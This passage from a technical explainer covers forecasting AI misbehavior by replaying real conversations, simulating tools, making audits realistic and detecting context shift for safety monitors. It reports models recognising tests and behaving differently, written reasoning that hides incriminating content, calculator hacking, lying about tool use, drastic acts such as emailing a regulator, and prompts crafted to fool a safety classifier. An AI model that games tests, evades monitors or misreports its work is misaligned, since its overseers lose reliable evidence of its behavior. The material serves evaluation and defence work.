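The choice of conversations to replay affects the forecast. A long sampling period covers more uses and evens out seasonal changes, while a short, recent one better resembles the conversations the new model will have. For the shop, an archive from December would contain many questions about returning gifts and would be a poor guide to a launch in March. Williams and colleagues chose long periods, such as seven weeks of GPT-5.2 conversations, but later doubted this choice. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues now suggest using the most recent conversations.

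Even conversations from this morning contain the old model's replies. Replay stops after one new response, so it can't show the contexts that the candidate would create over many turns, or the mistakes that would compound in them. In the earlier example, a new assistant retries failed refunds. Suppose 2 percent of its contexts contain three or more failed attempts, and it misbehaves in 10 percent of those and in 0.1 percent of the rest. Its overall misbehavior rate is then about 0.3 percent. Even a perfect replay of the old assistant's conversations, which lack those repeated failures, would forecast 0.1 percent, no matter how many were replayed.

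This problem seems to have been small in ChatGPT. The prefix errors were modest, and in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

A developer can get contexts closer to the candidate's own by letting a small group use an early version. For one part of its GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI took prefixes from its employees' work with both GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The shop could do the same with a few hundred customers, provided staff watched those conversations closely.

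Replaying only one response is also less limiting for agents, because a single response can include hundreds of tool calls. The candidate then reads the results of its own earlier actions during the replay, so an early mistake can affect later steps. This works only if the tools behave as they would in production.

### Simulating the tools

Tool calls are difficult to replay because their results depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. An untested model with access to the live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as deleting data.

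Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any temporary failures
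- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged realism by reading a prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and trying to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6 percent of cases without the aids and in 49.5 percent with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

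A result near 50 percent shows only that this judge couldn't tell the two apart. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for newer candidates, and it chose the simulated version in about 42 percent of cases. The average may also hide cases where the simulation is less realistic. Williams and colleagues point out that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, so the simulator has the least information in the newest contexts.

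The forecasts give some support to the method. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behavior were close to the real ones. In a later replay, seriously misaligned actions were more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI observed an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model.

### Whether the model recognises the test

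A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because everything up to the last user message is real.

Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of recognition in GPT-5.2, comparing real conversations, replayed ones and standard tests. The standard tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive.

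| Sign | Real conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how others will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised standard tests mainly by their format, such as a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

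Results for a newer model are less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Because several models produced the original conversations, these figures don't show how much of Astra's awareness was caused by the replay. Comparing Astra's replayed responses with its own responses in actual use would show this.

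OpenAI also compared the models only on tasks where neither had shown awareness in its reasoning, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This comparison can't exclude tasks where a model was aware but didn't write it down. The same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Because the graders rely on that reasoning to find misbehavior, flags may have dropped partly because Astra's misbehavior was harder to see.

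Astra recognized specially written tests far more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41.1 percent of its samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Making synthetic audits more realistic

Developers also need to test situations that are rare in real traffic, such as an agent finding evidence of a crime. Petri is a common tool for this. A language model called the auditor receives a short description of a scenario, then plays both the user and the tools. The tested model takes part from the first message, so later contexts include its own replies, unlike in single-response replay. But because the auditor chooses the situations, the share of audits with bad behavior does not predict the rate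 in production.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tries two ways to make such audits look more like real use. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the most realistic version. The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code, so it receives the same instructions and tool descriptions as in production.

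To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the audit.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 49.5 percent for replayed coding tasks. In the replay, the two versions shared a task and a prefix, so the judge could distinguish them only by the final response. In the audits, the scenario itself could also reveal that it was a test.

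Ahlqvist and colleagues removed that clue by re-creating real tasks, starting each audit with the first user message from one of 50 real Claude Code sessions. They then had the tested model compare each audit with the original session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the audit over the original session less than 20 percent of the time, even with the better of the two methods, and combining the methods did not help. A real request is therefore not enough to make an audit convincing if a model invents everything that follows. Replay with tool simulation starts with much more real material, including the earlier conversation and often the original tool results.

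More realistic audits also produced different misbehavior. In ordinary audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often received and refused openly harmful requests. In the more realistic ones, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in the realistic audits, partly because they left out the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Testing a monitor only on ordinary audits would therefore cover many blunt requests but few of the gradual ones that Sonnet went along with.

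Critique refinement can pull an audit away from the scenario the tester wanted. A grader's score for how well the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, although the fall was smaller for the other models. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to run longer audits instead, they found more worrying behavior, but in less realistic conversations.

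### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers and small companies can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real rates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

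*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. It found that 95 percent of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish common misbehavior from rare misbehavior, but not to set a monitor's expected alarm rate. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the WildChat conversations predated the behavior.

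The forecasts were worst for agentic behavior, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Forecast errors in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll put in this group were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. The shop's assistant looks up orders and issues refunds, so WildChat would be a poor source of prefixes for it.

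Outside researchers also seldom see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger effect for one category, hiding uncertainty from the user, where the error roughly tripled.

### How rare a behavior the replay can find

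Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior must be before an audit can be expected to find it. They assumed their auditor notices any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 percent chance that any sufficiently common kind would appear fewer than ten times, which limits the chance for each kind to 0.5 percent.

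If a behavior has rate θ and the sample contains N responses, the expected number of cases is Nθ. An expected number of ten is not enough, because chance would leave fewer than ten cases in about 46 percent of samples. The chance falls to 0.5 percent when the expected number is about 20, so the lowest detectable rate is

θ = 20 ÷ N

For the roughly 700,000 conversations in the audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic, this gives 0.00286 percent, or about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehavior. Smaller samples have higher limits:

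| Responses in the sample | Lowest detectable rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 200,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 700,000 | 0.00286% (1 in 35,000) |

The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behavior using prefixes from a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so the limit before release was probably higher than the 0.003 percent that applied afterwards. If the shop replays 10,000 conversations, it could easily miss a new kind of fraud that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000.

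These limits assume that the auditor never overlooks a behavior that appears ten times. Williams and colleagues have tested that assumption on only one new behavior, calculator hacking. False alarms are another difficulty. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 70 false flags along with 20 real cases, and someone would have to read them all to find out whether the behavior exists.

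A uniform sample of any practical size is unlikely to include very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10 percent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the prefixes that are likely to cause failures and weighting the results to correct the estimated rate. That would still miss a failure that depends on a new tool or feature if none of the old prefixes lead the model to use it.

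## Detecting context shift in live traffic

Once the new assistant is answering customers, the shop can compare the assistant's contexts with the reference as they arrive, rather than having to forecast them. Staff can check only a small share of live conversations, so most detection methods work without labels and look for a change in the distribution of the data.

Whole conversations are hard to compare, so the shop first has to reduce each one to something simpler, such as the monitor's score, an embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's content), or a structured summary with fields like topic, language and length. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends choosing a score tied to safety or performance, estimating how it behaves in a reference period, and raising an alarm when it departs persistently from that behavior.

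### Comparing monitor scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two sets of scores. For every possible score x, take the share of reference conversations that score x or less, F_ref(x), and the same share of recent conversations, F_new(x). The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose the shop compares its latest 100 conversations with the 10,000 in the reference and finds the largest gap at a score of 0.40:

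| Score | Reference at or below it | Latest 100 at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 35% | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| 0.62 | 95% | 87% | 0.08 |

D is therefore 0.22. If both sets came from the same distribution, D would exceed about 0.14 in only 5 percent of such comparisons, so the shop has good evidence of a shift.

The largest gap is often in the middle of the distribution, but the false positive rate depends on the highest scores. In the table, the share of conversations above the alarm threshold of 0.62 has risen from 5 to 13 percent, a gap of only 0.08. If only the highest scores had changed, the KS test would probably have missed the change. Counting alarms is more sensitive to this kind of change. If the true rate were still 5 percent, 100 conversations would produce 13 or more alarms only about 0.15 percent of the time.

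The KS test is also weak when few conversations have changed. If 1 percent of conversations are of a new kind, they can shift the underlying distribution by at most 0.01, however unusual their scores. With 10,000 reference scores, the cut-off for a 5 percent test never falls below about 0.014, even with unlimited production data.

If a monitor scores new contexts as ordinary, its scores do not reveal the shift. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with 22 harmful prompts that ended in text optimised to fool a DeBERTa-based safety classifier. A KS test on that classifier's scores detected the prompts in only 2 of 40 runs. The same test on the scores of another classifier, Llama Guard 3, detected them in 14 of 40, because the added text had mostly failed to fool it.

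### Comparing embeddings

Two conversations with the same score can have very different embeddings, so comparing embeddings can reveal shifts that scores hide. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by averaging the similarity between pairs of contexts. It usually measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is near 1 for embeddings that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how close counts as close. If x and x′ are random reference contexts and y and y′ random production contexts, then

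MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two reference contexts, 0.5 between two production contexts, and 0.4 between a reference context and a production context. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. The shop can find out how large a value chance could produce by pooling the contexts, splitting them at random many times, and recalculating MMD² for each split.

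With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is 0 only if the validation and production embeddings have identical distributions, so in principle it can detect any shift that the embedding captures. But it is weak on rare contexts. If a new kind of context makes up a share ε of production traffic and the rest matches validation, MMD² is ε² times what it would be if all production traffic were of the new kind. At 1 percent of traffic, it is one ten-thousandth as large.

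MMD also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of contexts, and two sets of 10,000 contain about 200 million pairs. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a test that needs less computation. It finds the nearest neighbors of each reference point in the pooled data and counts how many also come from the reference set. A shift separates the two sets, which raises the count. In their timings, the test still ran at sample sizes where MMD had run out of GPU memory. They also note that the embeddings of successive tokens in a text depend on each other, which breaks the assumption of independent samples. The shop would do better to use one embedding for each conversation.

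An MMD alarm does not indicate what changed or how much the change matters. Leong ran an MMD test on 120 streams of prompts with three kinds of shift, and it raised an alarm at the first opportunity in every stream.

### Summaries that protect privacy

A structured summary can help staff find what changed without reading customers' messages. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that takes this approach. Microsoft runs it in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users.

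After each session, a language model inside the protected production environment fills in 17 fields, including the user's intent, the subject and the urgency. Software measures four more: length in characters, length in words, language and the types of attached file. Only this summary leaves the protected environment, and the system adds up the summaries every day.

For each field, ProxyDrift calculates the distance d between the production data and a test set, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Because a raw distance is hard to interpret, it also shuffles the test set's shares among the field's possible values 50,000 times and takes the average distance, d₀. The alignment score is

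alignment = max(0, 1 − d/d₀)

A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to production than a random shuffle. If d is 0.1 and d₀ is 0.5, the score is 0.8. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to fields experts consider important and less to fields that largely repeat others.

Levit and colleagues compared a hand-built test set for creating Excel files with a week of production traffic from April 2026. The set scored 0.284 in this comparison, while a synthetic set generated to match production scored 0.917. The product's average accuracy grade was 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-built set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the mismatch had made the product look better than it was. However, staff had designed the hand-built set to cover the product's features, so its low score doesn't show how far traffic had moved over time.

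The evaluation measured how well test sets match production, not how quickly the system detects a new shift. A change that leaves all 21 fields the same would not affect the score. For example, if fraudsters found a new trick that worked through ordinary refund requests, the shop's summaries might look normal. Updating the model that fills in the fields could also change the summaries while the traffic stayed the same. The shop could check for this by having the updated model re-summarise a fixed set of old conversations.

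### Why repeated tests need a different threshold

False alarms accumulate over repeated tests, as they do over repeated replies in a conversation. If the shop runs an independent test with a 5 percent false alarm rate every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 78.5 percent. Over a year, it should expect about 18 false alarms. A stricter limit for each test would reduce that number but also make each test less sensitive.

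A betting test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every conversation that production differs from the reference. Let T_t be the measured value for conversation t, μ₀ the average value in the reference, and λ_t the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before the conversation arrives. The wealth after the conversation is

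W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(T_t − μ₀))

The bets must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative. As long as the true average stays at μ₀, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent, the shop raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, and the limit holds however often it checks.

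Suppose T is 1 if the monitor flags a conversation and 0 if it doesn't, μ₀ is 0.05, and the bet is always 2. Each flagged conversation multiplies wealth by 2.9, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.9. If the monitor flags 5 percent of conversations, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the rate rises to 13 percent, wealth typically grows by almost 5 percent per conversation and reaches 20 after about 64 conversations.

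A fixed bet works badly if the shift comes late. While the rate is still 5 percent, wealth shrinks in a typical run, although a few lucky runs keep the average at 1. After 1,000 ordinary conversations, the gambler typically has almost nothing left, and a shift to 13 percent would take more than another 1,000 conversations to detect. Adjusting the bets to past results helps, because a gambler with no evidence of a shift can bet very little.

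Another remedy is to keep starting new bets. Leong tried a test that starts a bet at every step, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises the alarm threshold to 50/α. Even under favourable assumptions, its guarantee covers only 50 steps. The test raised false alarms in at most 1 percent of unshifted streams, but it was much less sensitive for some classifiers. When a fifth of the prompts came from a shifted distribution, it detected the shift in 13 percent of streams scored by Llama Guard, compared with 97 percent for a KS test.

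Ville's inequality requires the true value of μ₀, and the shop has only an estimate. If the estimate is 5 percent and the true rate in validation was 5.3 percent, the bets slightly favor the gambler, who may eventually reach 20 without any shift. In Leong's simulations with 500 prompts per stream, a betting test with a nominal false alarm limit of 5 percent raised false alarms in 0.0 to 0.8 percent of streams when it had the true average. The range was 1.0 to 4.5 percent when the average was estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2 to 2.2 percent when it was estimated from 2,000. In longer streams, the effect of the same estimation error would have more time to build up.

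The average must also stay at μ₀ whatever happened in earlier conversations. A failure of the courier's tracking service can break this condition, because many conversations may score high in a row, so one high score makes another more likely. Weighted martingales, a version of betting tests that can allow for some shifts in the inputs, belong with the reweighting methods discussed later.

The betting test's guarantee may also make it slower to detect a shift. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 reference scores, the KS test was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and shift. It raised the alarm after 27.5 prompts on average, compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

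### How well the KS test detected shifts

Leong's main experiment used four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish, or public jailbreaks. The test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the run. To allow for repeated testing, Leong ran it on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This threshold controls false alarms only for streams about as long as the calibration streams.

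The test detected the shift in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8 percent. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms, since every shifted stream eventually triggered the test. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from about 24 prompts for public jailbreaks with DeBERTa to 94 for Singlish with Llama Guard.

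These shifts were easier to detect than most shifts the shop would face. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, and safety classifiers are built to score those two groups differently. The result is therefore weak evidence about shifts from one kind of harmless context to another, or about whether the classifiers had become less accurate. The change was also sudden and complete, so after 40 prompts about 40 percent of the window was new. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, the KS test detected the shift in at least 80 percent of streams only when the share of changed prompts was at least 20 percent. At that 20 percent share, detection took 365 prompts on average.

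One group of runs was meant to cover harmful passages inside long texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. As a result, 200 of the 300 texts contained only the harmless material around the passage. Alarms in these runs are not evidence that the test can find harm deep in a long context.

False alarms increased on more varied harmless traffic. To imitate production, Leong combined 3,768 prompts from public sources, including ordinary instructions, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. With the original threshold, the KS test's false alarm rate for DeBERTa scores rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on a sample of the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6 percent. Before the test, Leong removed prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62 percent of the creative writing, so the increase might have been larger with all the prompts.

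A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over time, is an alternative for slow or partial shifts. In Leong's simulation, it detected a shift affecting only 4 percent of prompts after about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because Leong could not reconcile one run's rate of almost 100 percent with another's 6.6 percent.

### Separating context shift from model change

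An alarm on live scores can come from new contexts, a changed model, or both. Xie lists several places where the change might lie, including the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its rules for refusing requests. If the shop has kept the old assistant, it can put both sets of contexts to both versions and run the same monitor on the replies. The table gives invented results for the share of replies flagged:

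| Contexts | Old assistant | Current assistant |
|---|---|---|
| From the reference | 5% | 6% |
| From recent traffic | 11% | 13% |

Switching to the new assistant on the reference contexts adds 1 percentage point, which is the effect of model change. Switching to the recent contexts with the old assistant adds 6 points, which is the effect of context shift. Together, these effects account for 7 of the 8 points in the rise from 5 to 13 percent. The remaining point arises because the two assistants differ more on the recent contexts than on the reference contexts.

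Comparing the old and new assistants on recent contexts works best with a monitor that reads text. A probe trained on the old assistant's activations may be less accurate on the new one's, and its errors could be mistaken for a change in behavior. The recent contexts are also off-policy for the old assistant, so its replies don't show how often it would have reached those contexts itself.

The old assistant must run with its original settings, or the comparison will mix in another kind of model change, which Doula and Mühlhäuser call inference-time model shift. They tested twelve combinations of numerical precision and temperature. In the comparison described earlier, the worst mismatched setting produced answer sets that contained the correct answer only 50.8 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. Failures were concentrated at low temperatures, but the effect varied between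 models and datasets. Some mismatches did little harm or made the sets too cautious.

One defence is to calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that their guarantee then holds for every setting they calibrated. The shop's monitor would use the highest threshold and miss more harm in settings where a lower one would have been enough.

### What audits with fixed prompts leave out

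A regulator or developer may want to know whether a model has changed without having access to its users' conversations. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, propose a betting test for this. It sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and another program scores the two responses, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. If the scores are b and b′, the test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

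(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

If the models behave alike, the numerator averages 1 and wealth does not tend to grow. The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and tested the resulting versions. With ε set to 0, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80 percent of trials, using at most 2,000 responses. Its false positive rate stayed below 5 percent.

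This test cannot detect context shift, because both models always receive the same prompts. If the shop's customers start asking about insurance, the audit prompts stay the same, and an unchanged assistant still behaves like the original on them. Adding insurance questions to the audit would show whether the two versions handle them differently, but not whether customers had begun to ask them.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures model change with fixed questions on topics such as accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests. Kaplan first compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure how much answers vary by chance. The method can reliably detect changes of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions.

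Even so, an audit's settings can hide a change in the model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share grew. If the shop turned reasoning off to save money, an earlier audit with reasoning on might not predict how the assistant would behave.

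### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

In December, questions about returning gifts may change the scores, embeddings and summaries all at once, even though the monitor handles these questions well. To learn whether a shift matters, the shop needs to know whether the monitor makes more mistakes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) test directly for harmful shifts in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use labelled cases to calculate a loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and raise an alarm when the average loss has increased. The test is not designed to detect shifts that leave the average loss unchanged.

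The labels limit what such a test can find. If staff at the shop checked 50 random conversations a day, they would soon notice a rise in false positives. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, they would see one harmful conversation every 200 days on average and learn almost nothing about missed harm. Checking more of the high-scoring conversations would not reveal harm that the monitor scores as safe.

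In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace live labels with a second model that estimates errors, and monitor the share of cases with a high estimated error. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) apply a similar idea to safety classifiers in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, using two probes that read the classifier's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for an "unsafe" verdict. A CUSUM test raises an alarm when verdicts with a high estimated chance of error become more common than in the reference data. The method can also reverse individual verdicts that the probes rate as more likely wrong than right.

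Sandoval and Topcu tested detection with Llama Guard 3 and ten kinds of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items, followed by 19,000 items in which the share of the new kind rose from 0 to 30 percent. The test detected the change in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5 percent. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the share began to rise, and about 420 of them were of the new kind. The test raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a shift.

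A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores did almost as well. It detected all 100 shifts at a median share of 13.4 percent and raised no false alarms in the 90 unshifted runs. The experiment therefore does not show that estimates of correctness are better at detecting shifts. It also doesn't test their main intended advantage, which is to avoid raising alarms during harmless shifts, because every new kind of traffic caused the classifier to make mistakes. The estimates also rely on probes trained on old contexts, which, like any learned monitor, may be wrong about new ones.

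After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu label new items and retrain the probes. With a limited number of labels, this brought the probes back to within a set tolerance of the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases. They also ran five sequences in which kinds of harm arrived one at a time, and each kind handled successfully was added to the reference before the next arrived. Two of the sequences ended with a kind of harm that raised no alarm. Because new items are labelled only after an alarm, an operator in these cases would have no new labels with which to check whether the shift was harmless.

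Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, recreate an observed shift in old labeled data, then measure how the model performs on it. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. In one example, a music service's model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them are likely to leave, or because a database error has replaced some of the figures with zeros. The error doesn't change whether subscribers intend to leave, but it may still make the model's predictions worse.

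The method reproduces a fault by applying it to the old records, and a population change by giving more weight to records that resemble current users. Treating one as the other can make the estimate inaccurate. When Leest and colleagues used only weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, the estimate was off by 0.01 for a real change in listening and by 0.16 for the database error. Across twelve public datasets with missing values, estimates that reproduced both kinds of change had an average error of 0.026, compared with 0.048 for estimates that assumed no change in performance.

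They also found that a large shift can have little effect on performance. In one week of a simulated deployment, the model was missing profile data for many users, but restoring it would hardly have improved the predictions. Correcting a smaller-looking problem with payment types would have helped more. Two weeks later, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that none of the simulated faults could explain. All the experiments used tables of data with simulated faults, and the main ones assumed engineers already knew which fault had occurred.

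The shop could use the same approach if a software update began cutting off long transcripts before the monitor read them. The shop would shorten the reference transcripts in the same way, keep their labels, and run the monitor again. Reproducing an outage of the courier's tracking service would take more work, because the assistant would have to continue from the failed lookup and staff would have to label its new replies.

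## Reweighting validation data to match production

When production contexts drift away from the validation data, a monitoring team can sometimes reweight the examples it has already labeled instead of labeling a new sample. If long conversations have become more common, for example, the team can count each long conversation in the validation data more heavily. This method, called importance weighting, can correct only some kinds of context shift, and a weighted validation set carries less information than an unweighted one of the same size.

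### How the weights work

Suppose the shop wants to know its monitor's false positive rate in production. Let f(c) be the chance that the monitor flags a harmless case with context c. The rate is the sum of f(c) over all contexts, each multiplied by its probability in production, P_prod(c). Multiplying and dividing by the probability in validation, P_val(c), gives

Σ P_prod(c) · f(c) = Σ P_val(c) · w(c) · f(c), where w(c) = P_prod(c) ÷ P_val(c)

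The importance weight w(c) is how many times more likely a context is in production than in validation. The right-hand side is an average over validation, so the shop can estimate it by multiplying each validation result by its weight and averaging. This requires two conditions:

- The outcome for a given context, f(c), must be the same in validation and production. A new assistant that replies differently can break this condition.
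- Every context that occurs in production must have some chance of appearing in validation. Otherwise the weight would involve dividing by zero.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states a slightly weaker form of the second condition, which allows contexts with f(c) = 0 to be missing because they add nothing to the sum. This rarely helps the shop, which can't know that a context never causes false alarms without testing it.

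Suppose 1 percent of the shop's 10,000 validation conversations are long, compared with 30 percent in production, and that nothing else has changed. Each long conversation gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30, and each short one gets 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. If the monitor flags 20 of the 100 long conversations and 480 of the 9,900 short ones, the unweighted rate is 5 percent. The weighted rate is

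(20 × 30 + 480 × 0.71) ÷ 10,000 = 9.4 percent

Almost two-thirds of this estimate comes from just 20 conversations. The effective sample size measures how much information such a lopsided sample carries:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is about 1,050, so weighting has reduced the shop's sample by roughly nine-tenths. *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021) traces the idea to Kish (1965) and explains it as the size of an unweighted sample whose average would have the same variance. The formula assumes that results vary about equally whatever their weight, but in this example the long conversations have both larger weights and more varied results. The true standard deviation of the weighted average is therefore about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,050 unweighted conversations.

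If the shop expects the shift, it can avoid most of this loss by collecting 5,000 long and 5,000 short conversations. The weights would then be 0.6 and 1.4, and the effective sample size would be about 8,600. *Estimating Great Expectations* shows that the best sample for estimating an average includes each item in proportion to its probability times the size of its result. For a rare failure, this means collecting many contexts that are likely to cause it and giving them low weights.

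If the validation data contains no long conversations, reweighting cannot help, because the shop has no results from them to reweight. The effective sample size would not reveal this problem, because all 10,000 short conversations would have the same weight, 0.70, giving the highest possible value, 10,000. The average weight is a better check. True weights average 1 over the validation distribution if it covers every production context, but here they average 0.70 because 30 percent of production has no counterpart. Many methods, including importance sampling as *Power-SMC* (2026) describes it, divide by the total weight, which hides the low average.

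These weights suit the false positive rate because nearly all production traffic is harmless. The false negative rate should instead be weighted by how common each context is among harmful production cases. To calculate those weights, the shop would have to know what current harmful traffic looks like, including the harm its monitor misses.

### Contexts that the model helped to write

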